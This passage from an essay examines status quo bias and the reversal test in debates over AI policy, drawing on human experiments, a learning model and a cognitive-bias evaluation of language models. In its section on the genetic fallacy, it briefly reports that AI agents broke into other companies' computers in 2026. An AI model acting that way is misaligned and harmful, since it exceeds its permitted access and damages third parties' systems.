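They found the strongest effect in a question about dividing a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. The odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current split as when another one was. They also found the bias in the questions about investments and college jobs, but little or none in the question about a car's colour, where the 1988 study had found it for every colour. The colour question didn't describe anything as a gain or a loss, so the 1988 result was one reason to think that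 loss aversion can't fully explain status quo bias. The new result weakens that reason.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the colour question differs because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the order and knows exactly what will arrive. In the other questions, people may have imagined difficulties that the questions didn't mention, such as moving house for a new job. If so, some of what looks like bias is a sensible response to transition costs. This explanation fits the job question better than the investment question, where people were told that taxes and commissions would be insignificant.

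All of these choices were hypothetical, but people also favour the status quo when real money is at stake. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, had students at the University of St Andrews choose between two lottery tickets. The tickets were worth the same on average, but one was riskier and had a larger top prize. Of the students who started with neither ticket, 34% chose the risky one. Of those who were first given the risky ticket in an envelope, 61% kept it. This second group could also choose a third ticket that was plainly worse than the safe one, which complicates the comparison. In another group that saw all three tickets but started with none, 45% chose the risky one.

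The students' explanations also changed. Without a starting ticket, 31% of those who gave a clear reason said they wanted the largest possible prize or liked risk. Among those who were offered three tickets and started with the risky one, 68% did. Only one student in that group mentioned the convenience of keeping what they had. The larger prize was a real advantage, so a tester who asked these students to justify their choice would have heard a good reason. But owning the ticket seems to have affected how much that reason mattered to them.

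### When an unbiased person would keep avoiding something

Someone can also look biased because they learned from experience in the best way available. In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) imagines a person returning to camp who sees the grass move. They can cross it and risk a snakebite, which would be painful but not fatal, or take a long detour. They face this choice repeatedly and don't know how likely a snake is. They find out whether there was a snake only if they cross.

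Let *A* be the cost of the detour, *G* the cost of crossing safely and *B* the cost of being bitten. Someone who knew the chance of a snake should take the detour when it is above

*p*\* = (*A* − *G*)/(*B* − *G*)

Suppose the detour loses 1 point, a safe crossing loses none and a bite loses 10. Crossing is then better if the chance of a bite is below 10%. Suppose the true chance is 5%, but the person doesn't know this and updates an estimate after each crossing. An unlucky run of bites could raise the estimate to 20%, and the person would switch to the detour. They would then never cross again, because the detour gives them no evidence that could lower the estimate.

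De Lara proves that the best strategy in this model switches at most once, from crossing to avoiding, and only after a bad outcome. Anyone who stops crossing when the true risk is below the limit must be overestimating the risk. To an observer, this person looks stubbornly attached to the detour and too worried about snakes, but nobody with the same information could have chosen a better strategy.

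A hospital could behave like this if it tried an AI system for scheduling operations, had two bad weeks and went back to its old method for good. The manager may be wrong about how often the system fails but not have status quo bias. In the model, however, people learn only from their own experience. If twenty other hospitals have published two years of results, an unbiased manager would read them and might try again. A tester should therefore ask what evidence has appeared since the bad experience and whether the person has looked at it.

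The model also describes someone who keeps taking a risk as long as nothing goes wrong. They may seem to have progress bias, even though continuing is their best strategy. But this defence, like Gans's case for learning by use, works only for harms that people survive.

### Bias tests on language models

People increasingly ask AI models to assess arguments, so it matters whether the models are biased too. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 biases that psychologists have found in people. To test for status quo bias, they gave each model a management decision with two options, one labelled as the current arrangement, and then repeated it with the label on the other option. A model with status quo bias tends to prefer whichever option has the label.

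The models answered on a seven-point scale. The researchers' usual score compares the answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ to the two versions:

(*a*₁ − *a*₂)/max(*a*₁, *a*₂)

For example, if a model's support for an option is 6 when that option has the label and 3 when the other one does, the score is 0.5. The score is zero if the label makes no difference and negative if it makes the option less attractive.

The models leaned the same way as people on most of the 30 biases, but on status quo bias they tended, unlike people, to prefer change. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, scored −0.43. A user who asked such a model whether a cautious policy was just attachment to the present might therefore have got an answer tilted against the policy. The setting may partly explain this result, because the need for a manager to make a decision may itself suggest that something is wrong with the current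 arrangement.

All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and are far less capable than today's, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave. But anyone can repeat the test on a newer model, using the argument they want it to assess. For instance, they could describe two rules for releasing AI models, one with a 60-day wait and one without, and change only which rule is already law. This is easier than testing a person, who would remember the first version, because a model can answer the second in a fresh conversation with no record of the first.

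### How far a failure should change an estimate

A failed test is evidence of bias, and its strength depends on how often unbiased people fail too. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that an objection to some use of AI stems from status quo bias. Suppose also that biased objectors fail the reversal test 80% of the time and unbiased ones 30% of the time. All these numbers are invented. After a failure, the chance of bias is

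(0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32/0.50 = 64%

If unbiased objectors fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the question is confusing, a failure means much less.

| How often unbiased objectors fail | Chance of bias after a failure | Chance of bias after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 16% |
| 60% | 47% | 25% |

With the lower failure rate, a second failure on an independent test would raise the chance of bias from 64% to about 83%. Asking the same question in different words wouldn't do this, because someone who couldn't answer it the first time will probably struggle again.

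The starting estimate matters as well. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula gives a rough idea of how it should vary. Suppose that 17% of people choose the status quo whatever it is, and that everyone else chooses as they would if there were no status quo. If a share *N* of people would pick an option on neutral terms, the proportion of its supporters who chose it only because it was the status quo is

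0.17(1 − *N*)/(0.17 + 0.83*N*)

This is about 40% when 20% of people would have picked the option anyway, and about 15% when half would have. So a tester should suspect bias more readily in people who defend an arrangement that few would choose from scratch. The car-colour result shows that the bias varies between questions, so these figures are only rough starting points.

An experiment could estimate the failure rates. The road-safety budget would suit it because the share spent on cars can go up or down. Researchers could offer two groups the same splits, telling only one group which split the commission already uses. They would then ask everyone in either group who chose that split why neither a higher nor a lower share would be better.

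Suppose the split is one that 20% of people choose on neutral terms, so that about 40% of its supporters in the second group chose it only because it was current. If 30% of its supporters in the first group fail and 50% in the second do, the failure rate *v* among the biased supporters follows from

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4*v* = 0.5

which makes *v* 80%. These results are invented too, and they assume that knowing the current split doesn't change how well unbiased people explain themselves.

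### Unspoken reasons and rehearsed answers

Many people know more than they can put into words. Suppose an AI system warns nurses when a patient is getting worse, and an experienced nurse opposes making it either more or less sensitive but can't say why the present setting is right. The nurse fails the reversal test. But the nurse may have seen staff ignore alarms that went off too often, and patients deteriorate unnoticed when alarms were too rare, without ever having combined these observations into an argument.

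Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains how this can happen. Intuition quickly and unconsciously compares a situation with past experience. People notice the resulting feeling but not what caused it, so asking them to look inward may not reveal the cause. A tester could ask the nurse to predict what would have happened in a dozen past cases if the system had been more sensitive, then check the records. If the predictions were accurate, the feeling would be worth taking seriously even if the nurse still couldn't explain it.

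The same account shows that this defence becomes weak when a situation is unlike anything a person has met. Weijers argues that the mind then compares the situation with experiences that may be irrelevant or even misleading. Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence, so a gut feeling that it would be a disaster, or that it would turn out fine, is much less informative than the nurse's feeling about alarms. Clarke's problem of people with opposing intuitions about risk is hardest to resolve in cases like this.

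Some people fail the test because they are bad at arguing. They may be nervous, speaking a second language, or defending their view for the first time. Someone who debates AI policy for a living has heard the usual questions many times and can discuss option value or backfiring fluently, even if those ideas have nothing to do with why they hold their view. Such answers, like the mechanisms people invent after the fact, may come from an existing bias.

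Practice makes the test less informative. If biased objectors learn the expected answers and fail 35% of the time, while unbiased ones still fail 30% of the time, a failure raises the tester's estimate of the probability that an objector is biased from 40% to only 44%, and a pass lowers it to only 38%. Testers will learn more from cases the person has not prepared for. They should also judge the content of an answer rather than its fluency. Naming one harm that would follow from each change, even hesitantly, is a better answer than saying confidently that the system is complex.

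### The genetic fallacy

Even conclusive proof that bias produced someone's belief would not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the *genetic fallacy*. Suppose someone distrusted AI agents in 2025 only because they were new, and predicted that the agents would break into other companies' computers. In 2026 some did, so the prediction was correct despite its poor basis.

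The origin of a belief matters when the belief itself is the evidence. Suppose a hospital director thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system will harm patients. An experienced doctor objects to the system without giving details, and the director raises the estimate to 60% out of respect for the doctor's judgment. If the director then learns that the doctor would have objected to any new system, the estimate should go back to about 30%. It shouldn't fall further, because the doctor's bias is no evidence that the system is safe. If the doctor had instead pointed to a fault in the software, the director could check for it and ignore the doctor's motives.

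For example, if people refuse to plug into the experience machine because of status quo bias, their refusal is poor evidence against hedonism, but hedonism may still be false. Weijers concludes that the improved story neither refutes hedonism nor strongly supports it.

The same applies to supporters of AI. Mechanize's stake in faster progress is a reason to check the claims of Barnett and his colleagues carefully, but it doesn't make their comparison between superintelligent humans and superintelligent AIs a bad one.

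### Testing both sides

People have an incentive to test only their opponents, and if they do, they will usually find failures, because even unbiased people sometimes fail. With the invented 30% failure rate, someone who tests ten unbiased opponents has a 97% chance of seeing at least one fail. Someone who asks a single unbiased opponent five independent reversal questions has an 83% chance of getting at least one failure. A tester can make either side look biased without lying, either by reporting only the failures or by changing the parameter or the baseline until somebody fails.

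The best protection is to fix the questions and the standard for passing before anyone answers, as Xiao and colleagues fixed their plans before collecting data. Suppose the dispute is about Amodei's proposed waiting period. Both sides could agree on a procedure like this:

1. Choose the parameter, which is the length of the wait, and two baselines. In one, there has never been a required wait. In the other, a 60-day wait has been law for five years.
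2. Assign one baseline at random to each person, whatever their views, and ask whether the law should require a 60-day wait.
3. Ask everyone whether a slightly longer or shorter wait than the one they prefer would be better, and why. For someone who wants no wait, ask only about a short one.
4. Write down in advance what counts as a pass. For example, a person might have to name a harm from moving in each available direction, say why it outweighs the benefit, and describe a result that would change their mind.
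5. Have one scorer from each side judge the answers without knowing who gave them, and publish every result, including disagreements between the scorers.

The random assignment in the second step measures bias in groups rather than individuals. If 45% of people would introduce the wait but 65% would keep it if it were already law, attachment to the status quo is a likely explanation, though some may want to avoid the trouble and expense of changing the law again. If more people would introduce the wait than would keep it, people may be favouring change for its own sake. Comparing the two camps' results would also show whether one is more attached to existing law.

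Scorers can tell which side an answer supports even when names are hidden, so they may still favour their own side. They can practise beforehand on a few invented answers and discuss any they score differently. They could also use an AI model as an extra scorer, but they should first give it the swapped-label test, since a model biased toward change could mark defenders of existing law too harshly.
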